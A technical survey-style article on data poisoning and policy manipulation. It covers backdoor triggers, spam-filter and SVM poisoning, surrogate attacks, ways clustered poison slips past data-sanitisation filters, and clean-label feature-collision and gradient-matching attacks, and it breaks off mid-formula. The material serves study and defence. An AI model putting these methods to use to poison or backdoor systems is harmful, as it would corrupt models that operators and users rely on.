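# Data Poisoning and Policy Manipulation Attacks on Learning Systems

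## What poisoning and policy manipulation are, and how they differ from adversarial examples

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Policy manipulation is the corresponding attack on an agent that learns by acting. The attacker changes the agent's behaviour by interfering with its observations, its rewards or its environment. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way these systems learn their behaviour from data. The best-known attack in that field, the adversarial example, differs in that it leaves the model unchanged. It is an input that an attacker has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong.

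Dalvi and colleagues tricked spam filters in 2004 by changing a few words per message, and the first poisoning attacks came between 2006 and 2010, against malware detection, spam filters and network monitors. Many papers nevertheless date the field to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks fail on pictures with changes too small for a person to notice. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field's first ten years, calls that date a misconception. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, after 16 hours because it had begun to post racist remarks, and Biggio and Roli count this as a poisoning attack.

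### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

Supervised learning starts from examples with the answers attached. Each example pairs an input $x_i$, such as the words of an email or the pixels of a photograph, with a label $y_i$, such as "spam" or "stop sign". The model is a function $f_w$ whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the weights $w$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's answers lie from the labels, and training looks for the weights that make the total loss small:

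$$w^\star \in \arg\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Neural networks do this by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. A planted example counts toward the sum above in the same way as a genuine one. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model on new inputs. The learning period is called training time, and the period of use is called test time.

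Reinforcement learning has no labels. At each step an agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment and takes an action $a_t$. It then receives a number, the reward $r_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state $s_{t+1}$. The rule by which it chooses an action in each state is its policy, $\pi$. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

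$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. If an agent knows the best achievable $Q$, it can act well by picking the action with the highest value in every state. One common method, Q-learning, estimates these values from experience. After each step it pulls its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

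$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that followed. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that does this from raw input such as screen pixels. It stores past steps in a replay memory, draws random batches from that memory, and adjusts its weights to shrink $(y - Q(s,a))^2$. The target $y$ does the job that a label does in supervised learning, except that no person wrote it. The program computes it from the reward, the next state and the network's own estimates, so an attacker who alters the reward or the next state has in effect altered the label.

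### Moving an input, or moving the boundary

An adversarial example is the answer to a search over inputs. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score that a trained classifier gives to class $k$. The attacker starts from an input $x$ whose true class is $k$ and, in Biggio and Roli's formulation, looks for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \Big[\max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x')\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}$$

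The bracket measures how far the highest score among the wrong classes exceeds the score of the correct class, and the constraint keeps the altered input within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. Further constraints can keep each pixel within its legal range or forbid changes to part of a picture. The weights stay fixed. For a neural network, the gradient of the scores with respect to the input gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and the attacks that need the least computation use only the gradient's sign.

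Szegedy and colleagues had instead searched for the smallest change that alters the answer. Biggio and Roli object that this measures a model's sensitivity rather than its security. An attacker who can get away with a change of size $d_{\max}$ will use all of it to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. Biggio and Roli also apply the term "adversarial examples" to altered training data. The usage has since narrowed, and Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reserve the term for inputs that deceive a model at test time.

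Poisoning puts a second problem inside the first. The attacker chooses a set of poisoned examples $D_p$, the learner trains on the clean data $D_{\text{tr}}$ and the poison together, and the attacker cares about the model that comes out:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L\big(D_{\text{val}},\, w^\star\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\star \in \arg\min_w\; L\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, w\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a whole data set, and $D_{\text{val}}$ is clean data on which the attacker measures the damage. An attacker who wants particular errors instead gives $D_{\text{val}}$ the wrong labels of their choice and minimises the loss on those. Either way, the attacker influences the weights only through the data, and cannot tell whether a given poison works without training a model on it or predicting what training would do. Optimising a poison therefore takes much more computation than optimising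 an adversarial example. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a procedure in which the attacker trains a model until it converges, adjusts the poison against it, and trains again. Exact solutions exist for simple models, but the attacker has to approximate for large networks. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier survey, treats most other poisoning methods as heuristics for this same two-level problem.

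To see the difference, suppose every input is a single number. The training data contain 100 points at 0 labelled A and 100 points at 10 labelled B. The learner computes the mean of each class and gives a new input the label of the nearer mean, so the boundary lies at the midpoint, 5. (This is training in the sense above, because a mean minimises the sum of squared distances to its points. The two means are the weights.) The learner labels an input at 6 as B, and the attacker wants it labelled A.

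With an adversarial example, the attacker changes the input, for example from 6 to 4.9. The means stay at 0 and 10, so anyone else who submits a 6 still gets B.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds eight points at 30, labeled A, to the training data and leaves the input unchanged. The mean of class A becomes $240/108 \approx 2.2$, and the boundary moves to about 6.1. The learner now classifies the input at 6 as A, along with every other input between 5 and 6.1, whoever submits it. The attacker needs at least eight points at 30, since seven would move the boundary only to 5.98. The poison rate is 8 examples in 208, or just under 4%. The learner still classifies all 200 original points correctly, so testing its accuracy on ordinary data would not reveal the attack.

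### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of such attacks, numbered AI 100-2. The latest edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), although Vassilev has described the taxonomy as "maintained annually". The taxonomy treats an attacker's knowledge and capabilities separately. This distinction is useful because someone can know every weight in a model and be unable to change any of them, or add data to a training set without having seen the rest of it.

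A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture, settings and training data. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to find out how much damage an attack could do. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to send it queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

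Attackers who lack the real model often design the attack on a surrogate, a model they train to imitate it. The method relies on transferability, the tendency of an attack designed on one model to work on another trained for the same task. Papers label these attackers differently. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, classifies an attacker with partial knowledge and a surrogate as black-box, while NIST's definitions would often make the same attacker grey-box. Biggio and Roli add that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks a classifier of animal pictures, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. These labels are therefore of little use to a reader unless the paper also specifies what the attacker knew and had access to.

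The two kinds of attack also need different knowledge, as the number line shows. An attacker who can only query the model can find the boundary by trying 5, then the middle of whichever half contains it, and so on. Seven queries locate it to within 0.1, which is all an adversarial example requires. (Against real image classifiers, recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.) But the attacker cannot tell from the boundary's position whether each class has 100 training points or 10,000. If it is 10,000, the eight poisoned points move the boundary only to 5.01 and the attack fails, because it would need 715. A poisoner has to know or guess how much data there is and how the learner will use it, which is hard to infer from a trained model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* reports that most black-box poisoning attacks use surrogates, and this may be part of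 the reason.

### What the attacker can change

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the test inputs or the source code of the learning algorithm, or may be able to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that applies to attackers who can plant examples but cannot choose their labels. Changing a model's parameters directly is called model poisoning, though some papers, including *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), call it simply "poisoning".

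The number of points an attacker must add or relabel depends heavily on these permissions. If the learner on the number line accepts any value, one point at 203 labeled A pushes the boundary past 6. If it rejects values outside 0 to 10, the attacker must either add 26 points at 10 labeled A or switch the labels on 26 of the existing B points, which is called label flipping.

Suppose now that a human checks every label. The attacker can still add twelve points at 30 with the label B. Those labels are correct, since 30 lies far out on B's side. But the new points raise the mean of class B to 12.1 and the boundary to just under 6.1, so the learner now classifies the input at 6 as A. This is clean-label poisoning, in which the planted examples carry labels that look right to a person.

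NIST's six capabilities leave out most of what is peculiar to reinforcement learning, including rewards and environments. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) gives a fuller list for agents, using a self-driving car as its main example. An attacker can change the environment, for instance by moving obstacles on the road, or interfere with the sensors by dazzling a camera with a laser. If the reward depends on the distance to a destination, false GPS signals falsify the reward. An intruder with access to the software can edit the replay memory. Tampering with the actuators makes the car carry out a different action from the one it chose, so the memory fills with false records of what each action leads to. The literature review in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) covers attacks on rewards, actions, the rules by which one state leads to another, and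 batches of recorded experience.

Behzadan and Munir also explain why defences for supervised learning do not carry over easily to reinforcement learning. Supervised learning assumes that the training data come from one fixed distribution, so a defender can look for the shift that poisoning causes. A reinforcement learning agent changes its own data as it explores and its behaviour changes, so a shift is not evidence of an attack.

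### What the attacker wants, and why backdoors blur the line

Some attackers want to make the system useless to everybody, which NIST calls an availability attack. In the number line example, this takes 51 points at 30 with the label A, about a fifth of the data. The mean of class A then lies slightly beyond that of class B, so the learner labels every original point B and gets half of them wrong. Such attacks require many poisoned points, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary performance measures usually expose them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* found in 2022 that the known availability attacks on deep networks required control over a large share of the training set, and left open whether they were practical.

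Other attackers want to cause one specific error, as in the attack on the input at 6. NIST calls this targeted poisoning. Changing the simple learner's answer at 6 also changes its answer at 5.5, but poisoning can shift a neural network's boundary around a single picture and leave the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged.

The remaining goal is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular feature of the input, the trigger, appears. To show one, we add a second coordinate to the number line. This coordinate is 0 in all honest data, and the attacker adds ten points at (10, 40) with the label A. The learner still classifies an ordinary B input at (10, 0) as B. If the input's second coordinate is changed to 40, it lies 37.5 from the mean of class A and 40 from the mean of class B, so the learner classifies it as A. The learner has learned to associate a second coordinate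 of 40 with A, much as an image classifier learns to associate a small patch with the label the attacker gave to training pictures containing it.

Poisoning takes place during training and adversarial examples are used after it, while a backdoor requires action at both stages. The poisoned data cause no error until somebody presents the trigger, which has no special effect on a model trained without those data. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. However, an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code or the parameters, without touching the training data. And if the trigger is an everyday object, such as the sunglasses that Wenger and colleagues used against face-recognition systems, a stranger could in principle set it off by accident.

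A triggered input can also look just like an adversarial example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single fixed patterns that make an unpoisoned network misclassify most images to which an attacker adds them. The two differ in how a cleanly trained model treats the same input. The fixed patterns still cause errors in such a model, whereas in the example above, a learner that never saw the ten extra points puts (10, 40) in class B, so that error comes from the poison.

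### How usage of "policy manipulation" varies

An agent at a fork in a road receives an immediate reward of 1 for turning left. Turning right gives nothing at first and 2 one step later, which is worth 1.8 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent learns to turn right. If an attacker reduces the delayed reward from 2 to 1 during training, the value of turning right falls to 0.9 and the agent learns to turn left. It keeps turning left after the attack ends, unless it resumes learning from the true rewards. A second attacker instead alters the camera image after training, so that the fork looks like a place where left is the better turn. The agent turns left this time, but its policy is unchanged, so it still turns right whenever it sees the unaltered image.

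"Policy manipulation" can mean either of these attacks. Behzadan and Munir do not define the phrase, but they define an agent's integrity as its ability "to learn or enact policies in the manner intended by the designer". An attack during training interferes with learning the policy, and an attack on the trained agent interferes with enacting it. NIST's index of attacks has no entry for "policy manipulation". "Policy induction" is narrower and means steering the agent towards a policy the attacker has chosen during training.

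Related terms are also used inconsistently. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "adversarial policy" for the behaviour that the attacker wants to induce in the victim. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use it for the policy of a hostile player whose actions make the victim fail. The second usage is more helpful because "target policy" already covers the first, and because the hostile player needs no access to the victim's data, rewards or sensors. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* also counts false rewards as "environment poisoning", while *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists reward poisoning separately.

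In reinforcement learning, the same attack can be both an adversarial example and poisoning, even without a hidden trigger. Behzadan and Munir count adversarial examples among the means of attacking an agent that is still learning. Suppose the attacker alters the screen image that a DQN agent sees after a move. The altered image can immediately mislead the network about which action to take next. The agent also stores the image in its replay memory as $s'$, which changes the target $y$ that the network trains on each time it samples that transition.

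## Poisoning a spam filter and a support vector machine

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that learns from mail labeled as spam or legitimate. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker could make it useless by sending it spam full of ordinary words. Spammers had long disguised their messages to get past filters, but training on these emails changed the filter itself, so that it began to block legitimate mail.

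SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, mostly words, and gives each token $w$ a spam score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers that contain $w$. A correction pulls the scores of rarely seen tokens towards a default value. To classify a new message, the program selects up to 150 tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines those scores into one number between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as ham and one above 0.9 as spam. Anything in between gets the label "unsure", which is nearly as annoying for the user as a wrong answer.

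Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a word occurs in 20 of the ham and 2 of the spam. Its score, leaving out the correction, is 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 spam emails containing the word and the filter retrains on them, the score rises to 0.83. A more common word that occurs in 500 ham and 50 spam messages also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23, so the attack has a larger effect on rarer words. The attacker's emails really are spam, so no labels have been falsified.

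Each word's score depends only on its own counts, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. The best attack email therefore contains every word that the victim's legitimate mail might contain. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can approximate this with a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more harm because it included slang and misspellings. In both versions, the attacker only had to get the emails into the training data, marked as spam. Neither required a copy of the filter, access to the victim's mail or any queries to the filter.

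With 101 such emails added to 10,000 training messages, the Usenet attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham. It hardly changed how the filter classified spam, but a user who keeps losing legitimate mail will turn the filter off and then see the spam anyway. The 1% poison rate is a share of messages, however, and the attack emails are very long. When they made up 2% of messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, or about 86% of the tokens in the training data.

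An attacker who knows more can target particular emails. For example, a company bidding for a contract could try to keep a competitor's bid from reaching the client by sending the client spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and staff. Nelson and colleagues simulated this kind of attack with 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

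Their main defence measured the harm each email does. The defender trains a small filter with and without the email and compares the mistakes on 50 other messages. In a preliminary test, every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a threshold between the two caught every attack email without a false alarm. The defence failed against the selective attack because those emails target a future message, which the 50 test messages may not resemble.

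### One point against a support vector machine

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so an attacker can predict each word's effect. Most learners fit all their weights together, which makes it hard to tell which training example would do the most harm. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to calculate such an example.

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, by a boundary with as wide a gap as possible on either side. In its linear form it computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and classifies by the sign. Training minimises

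$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big)$$

The first term favours a wide gap, or margin. The second, the hinge loss, penalises each training point that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and the penalty grows with the point's distance past its own class's edge of the margin. The constant $C$ scales this penalty. At the minimum, the weights are a sum over training points, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, in which each $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $C$. Points safely beyond the margin have $\alpha_i = 0$, so removing them would not change the boundary. The remaining points, called support vectors, determine it.

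A poisoned point $x_c$ enters the sum as $\alpha_c y_c x_c$. The coefficient $\alpha_c$ cannot exceed $C$, but $x_c$ can be as large as the data format permits, so a distant point with the wrong label can tilt the boundary far. Biggio and colleagues therefore limited how far the point could be from the training data. They also extended the attack to SVMs with curved boundaries, which replace the dot product with a kernel $K$, another measure of similarity between two points.

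The attacker begins by copying a training point and flipping the copy's label. They retrain the SVM with this new point, $x_c$, included and measure the hinge loss on a separate validation set. They then need to find the direction in which moving $x_c$ increases the loss fastest. Moving $x_c$ changes the SVM's output directly, because $x_c$ appears in the sum for $w$, and indirectly, because retraining adjusts the other coefficients and $b$.

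The second effect is the difficult one, and trying out every possible direction would mean retraining each time. Biggio and colleagues avoid this by looking at the support vectors that lie exactly on the margin. After a small enough move of $x_c$ they are still on it, so $y_i f(x_i) = 1$ continues to hold for each of them, as does another condition of the optimum, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. Differentiating both conditions gives a system of linear equations:

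$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b / \partial u \\ \partial \alpha / \partial u \end{bmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc} / \partial u \end{bmatrix}$$

The subscript $s$ stands for the support vectors on the margin, $u$ for the movement of the poisoned point, and $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$. The solution predicts how the retrained SVM will change when the poisoned point moves in any direction, which gives the gradient of the validation loss. The attacker takes a short step along that gradient, retrains, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The steps are short because a long one could push a training point onto or off the margin, which would invalidate the equations. The procedure finds a local maximum of the loss, so a more harmful point may exist elsewhere.

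Biggio and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained linear SVMs on 100 images to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error on test digits from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabelled copy that the search started from did much less harm. With so few training images, the results varied widely from run to run, and one poisoned image in 101 is already a poison rate of about 1%.

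This is a white-box attack, so the attacker must know the learning algorithm and the training data. The attacker also chooses the poisoned point's label, which the spammer did not need to do. Any set of pixel values is an image, but someone attacking a spam filter this way would have to write an email that produces the calculated features.

### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge can run the same calculation on a surrogate model. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) tried this for an attacker who has the training data but does not know the learning algorithm. They used two linear classifiers and a neural network with ten hidden units, each trained on 100 examples of either email or software that might be ransomware. When the attacker had full knowledge and about 15%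 of examples were poisoned, the attack drove the linear classifiers' error on email up to 30% and the network's up to 25%.

Poison designed on one linear classifier did almost as much harm to the other. It did less, but still noticeable, harm to the neural network. Poison designed on the neural network lost most of its effect when used against the linear classifiers.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, considered an attacker with neither the training data nor the algorithm, and no way to query the model. This attacker knows which input features the model uses and collects data from a similar source to train a surrogate. Let $g$ be the gradient of the real model's validation loss with respect to the poisoned point, and $\hat g$ the same gradient on the surrogate. Moving the point a short distance $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$ raises the real model's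 loss by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The harm thus depends on how sensitive the real model is, which the attacker cannot change, and on how well the surrogate's gradient lines up with the real one. A further factor is how much the surrogate's loss varies from one training sample to another, because an attack tuned to the quirks of one sample may not work elsewhere.

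In the same analysis, the best surrogates for adversarial examples were simple models with strong regularisation, meaning a heavy penalty on large weights. For poisoning, the best surrogates were generally regularised about as strongly as the target, because their gradients aligned best with the target's. A poisoner therefore benefits from knowing how the victim trains, even without seeing the victim's data. In some of the experiments on handwritten digits, poison designed on a surrogate did more harm than poison designed on the real model. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother surrogates, on which the search for poison is less likely to stop at a poor local peak.

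Poisoned points crafted using simple linear surrogates had little effect on neural networks or random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such flexible models can fit a few odd training points without changing their predictions elsewhere.

### Removing the outliers

If harmful points lie far from the honest data, a defender might delete outliers before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studied two such filters together. One discards points too far from the centre of their labelled class. The other discards points too far from that centre as measured only along the line between the two class centres.

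Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack, so Steinhardt and colleagues calculated a ceiling on the damage from any poison that passes. Suppose the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ points to $n$ clean ones, all inside the region $\mathcal{F}$ that the filter accepts. For any choice of weights $w$, define

$$U(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(w; x, y)$$

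$U(w)$ is the loss on the clean data plus the most that the poison could add for the weights $w$. Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so that total cannot exceed $U(w)$ for any $w$. The loss on the clean data alone is no greater than the total, so the smallest $U(w)$ is an upper bound on the trained model's clean loss. If this bound is low, some model fits the clean data well and has little loss on any point the filter accepts. The argument assumes that the loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a minimum that is not the lowest. It also assumes that loss on the clean training data approximates loss on new data, and that the filter removes few important clean points.

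The ceilings differed greatly between data sets. On images of the digits 1 and 7, and on photographs of dogs and fish, the SVM's test error stayed at or below 4% under every attack Steinhardt and colleagues tried, even with 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. The certified ceilings were 7% and 10%. Film reviews from the website IMDB were much easier to poison. Three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error in classifying reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 23%. The review data have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to construct poisoned points that the defence accepts.

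These filters used the true class centres, which a real defender does not know. When Steinhardt and colleagues computed the centres from the poisoned data instead, the digit classifier was still safe with up to 5 poisoned points per 100 clean ones. At 30 per 100, the error reached 40%. The poisoned points had moved a class centre sideways, which rotated the line used by the second filter. That filter then accepted points far outside the original region.

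A year later, the same three researchers showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) that small amounts of poison could defeat a broader set of filters. They added three tests to the two above. The new tests discard points far from their nearest neighbours, points that a model trained on all the data fits badly, and points that depart from the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. None of the older attacks they tested got past the filters.

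Koh and colleagues' own attacks place the poisoned points close together. A point in a tight cluster has near neighbours even if the cluster is far from everything else. Training is also more likely to fit a cluster than a single stray point, so the poisoned points no longer stand out by their high loss. Clustering doesn't weaken the attack, at least for two-class SVMs and logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities). Koh and colleagues proved that if the accepted region is convex and fixed, copies of only two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that a more scattered attack can. Adding a little random noise keeps the copies from being exact duplicates.

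The two filters based on class centres are harder to fool this way, since a few points barely move a centre. Against these filters, the attacker treats the filter's limits as constraints. After each gradient step, they move the poisoned point back to the nearest position the filter accepts.

With 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, these attacks raised the error of an SVM spam filter from 3% to 24%, and the error on the IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five data filters the defender used. The gradient-based version did not appreciably change the error on the digits, as expected from the earlier ceilings. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the defender's procedure and even the test data. The poisoned emails and reviews consisted of word counts that need not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a human reader might have noticed poisoned examples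 that the data filters did not remove.

Koh and colleagues also warn against relying on stronger regularisation. Regularisation limits the influence of any one point, and Demontis and colleagues found that strengthening it made models less vulnerable. But it can also prevent a model from fitting the few poisoned points separately, so that they distort its other predictions. The two findings come from different attacks, and only Koh and colleagues designed theirs to pass filters.

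### Why the calculation is hard for large networks

The SVM attack is one case of a general formula for the gradient of the two-level poisoning problem. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss and $L$ for the validation loss, it is

$$\nabla_{x_c} L = -\,\big(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big)\,\big(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_w L$$

The first two factors describe how the trained weights respond when the poisoned point moves, and the last describes how the validation loss responds to the weights. The middle factor is the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. For $p$ weights, storing the matrix takes memory proportional to $p^2$, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. For a network with 450,000 weights, which is tiny by present standards, the matrix has about 200 billion entries and takes up roughly 800 gigabytes at four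 bytes each. The attacker would have to repeat the calculation after every step.

Some methods compute the required product without building the table. Koh and colleagues used one for their gradient attack and still found it too slow for the IMDB reviews, even though the model was linear. These methods also assume that training has reached an exact minimum, but engineers usually stop training a neural network before then. A network's loss also has many minima, so retraining may not end where the formula predicts.

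Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the exact minimum with a fixed number of training steps. Their method, back-gradient optimisation, runs those steps and then traces them backwards, accumulating the effect of the poisoned point. It recalculates the earlier weights as it goes instead of storing them all. Its running time is proportional to the number of steps, and it needs no surrogate.

They tried it on an image-recognition network with just over 450,000 weights, adding 10 poisoned digits to 1,000 training images. The network's error rose slightly, but not significantly. In the same set-up, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Poisoned digits designed using the logistic regression model had no effect on the network. This was a small proof of concept in which less than 1% of the images were poisoned, so it doesn't show how more poison would affect the network.

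In 2018, Demontis and colleagues still considered it an open problem to efficiently poison neural networks so that their overall error rises. Recent work on the exact formulation remains small in scale. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) tests a faster way to compute the required gradients by poisoning logistic regression and small networks, including one with two convolutional layers. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) poisons a regression model with 100 training points. Even for logistic regression, finding a provably optimal poison is still a research topic, which *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) takes up.

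## Changing one prediction with correctly labelled images

A small amount of poisoned data rarely raises a neural network's overall error by much, but some attackers need only one wrong prediction. Suppose someone wants a luggage scanner to classify their bag as safe. In clean-label targeted poisoning, they slightly alter some training images of other bags, which a human checker then labels correctly. The network trained on those images treats ordinary luggage as before but classifies the attacker's bag as safe, even though the attacker has not altered the scan of that bag or any label.

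The attacker calculates these small changes much as they would for an adversarial example, but puts the altered images into the training data. The trained network then misclassifies a different, unaltered image.

### Matching the target's features

An image classifier's early layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, called its features. The last layer computes a score for each class from those features alone. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack called feature collision that exploits this.

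The attacker picks a target image $t$, say a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class they want the fish to end up in, say a dog. They then search for a poison image

$$p = \arg\min_x\; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The result is an adversarial example with a correct label. It looks like a dog, so a human labels it "dog", but a network trained on clean data would classify it as a fish.

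Training on the poison pushes the network to call it a dog. Suppose that the early layers stay fixed and that the last layer classifies an image as a dog when $s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + c$ is positive. Then

$$|s(p) - s(t)| \le \lVert w\rVert\, \lVert f(p) - f(t)\rVert$$

The features of $p$ and $t$ are nearly equal, so the right-hand side is small. Once the poison's score exceeds it, the target's score must also be positive, so when the boundary rotates to include the poison, it also includes the fish.

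Retraining only the last layer of an existing network is a common form of transfer learning, which lets engineers build a classifier from little data. Shafahi and colleagues did this with InceptionV3, an image-recognition network, using 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned image. They repeated the attack for 1,099 targets and succeeded every time. Accuracy on other test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The attacker had to know the network's weights but not the training data. Knowing the weights is realistic when the victim starts from a published network. Shafahi and colleagues caution that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. Here the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

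A single poison image failed when the researchers retrained all the layers. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The last layer's decision boundary hardly moved.

Shafahi and colleagues therefore made about 50 poisons, each from a different base image, and blended the target into each at up to 30% opacity. The network could no longer easily separate the poisons from the target, so retraining moved the target's features into the wrong class along with theirs. When all the poisons came from one base image, the network learned to resist them, much as it does when engineers train it on adversarial examples.

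They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training images, a small network classified the target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. When the attacker wanted an airplane classified as a frog, the success rate was 53% for random airplanes and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence. The network in these tests started from weights already trained on clean data. The faint airplane was visible in some of the poisoned frogs.

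### Matching the target's gradient

If the victim trains a network from random weights, the attacker cannot know in advance which features it will learn. *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first clean-label attack to work in this setting. It approximates the two-level poisoning problem by simulating a few steps of the victim's training and tracing how the poison affects the outcome. The attacker has to repeat this across many networks, and *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this takes as much computation as almost 9,000 passes through the training data.

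Geiping and colleagues' own attack, gradient matching, is much cheaper. An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the target image $x_t$ to the training data with the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. Training would then adjust the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on that pair, which has the gradient

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is now the whole network. Without control of the labels, the attacker can still alter other images so that their gradients point in the same direction. They take $P$ training images that really do belong to class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and add a small change $\Delta_i$ to each. The combined gradient of these images is

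$$g_p(\Delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \Delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

and the attacker minimises

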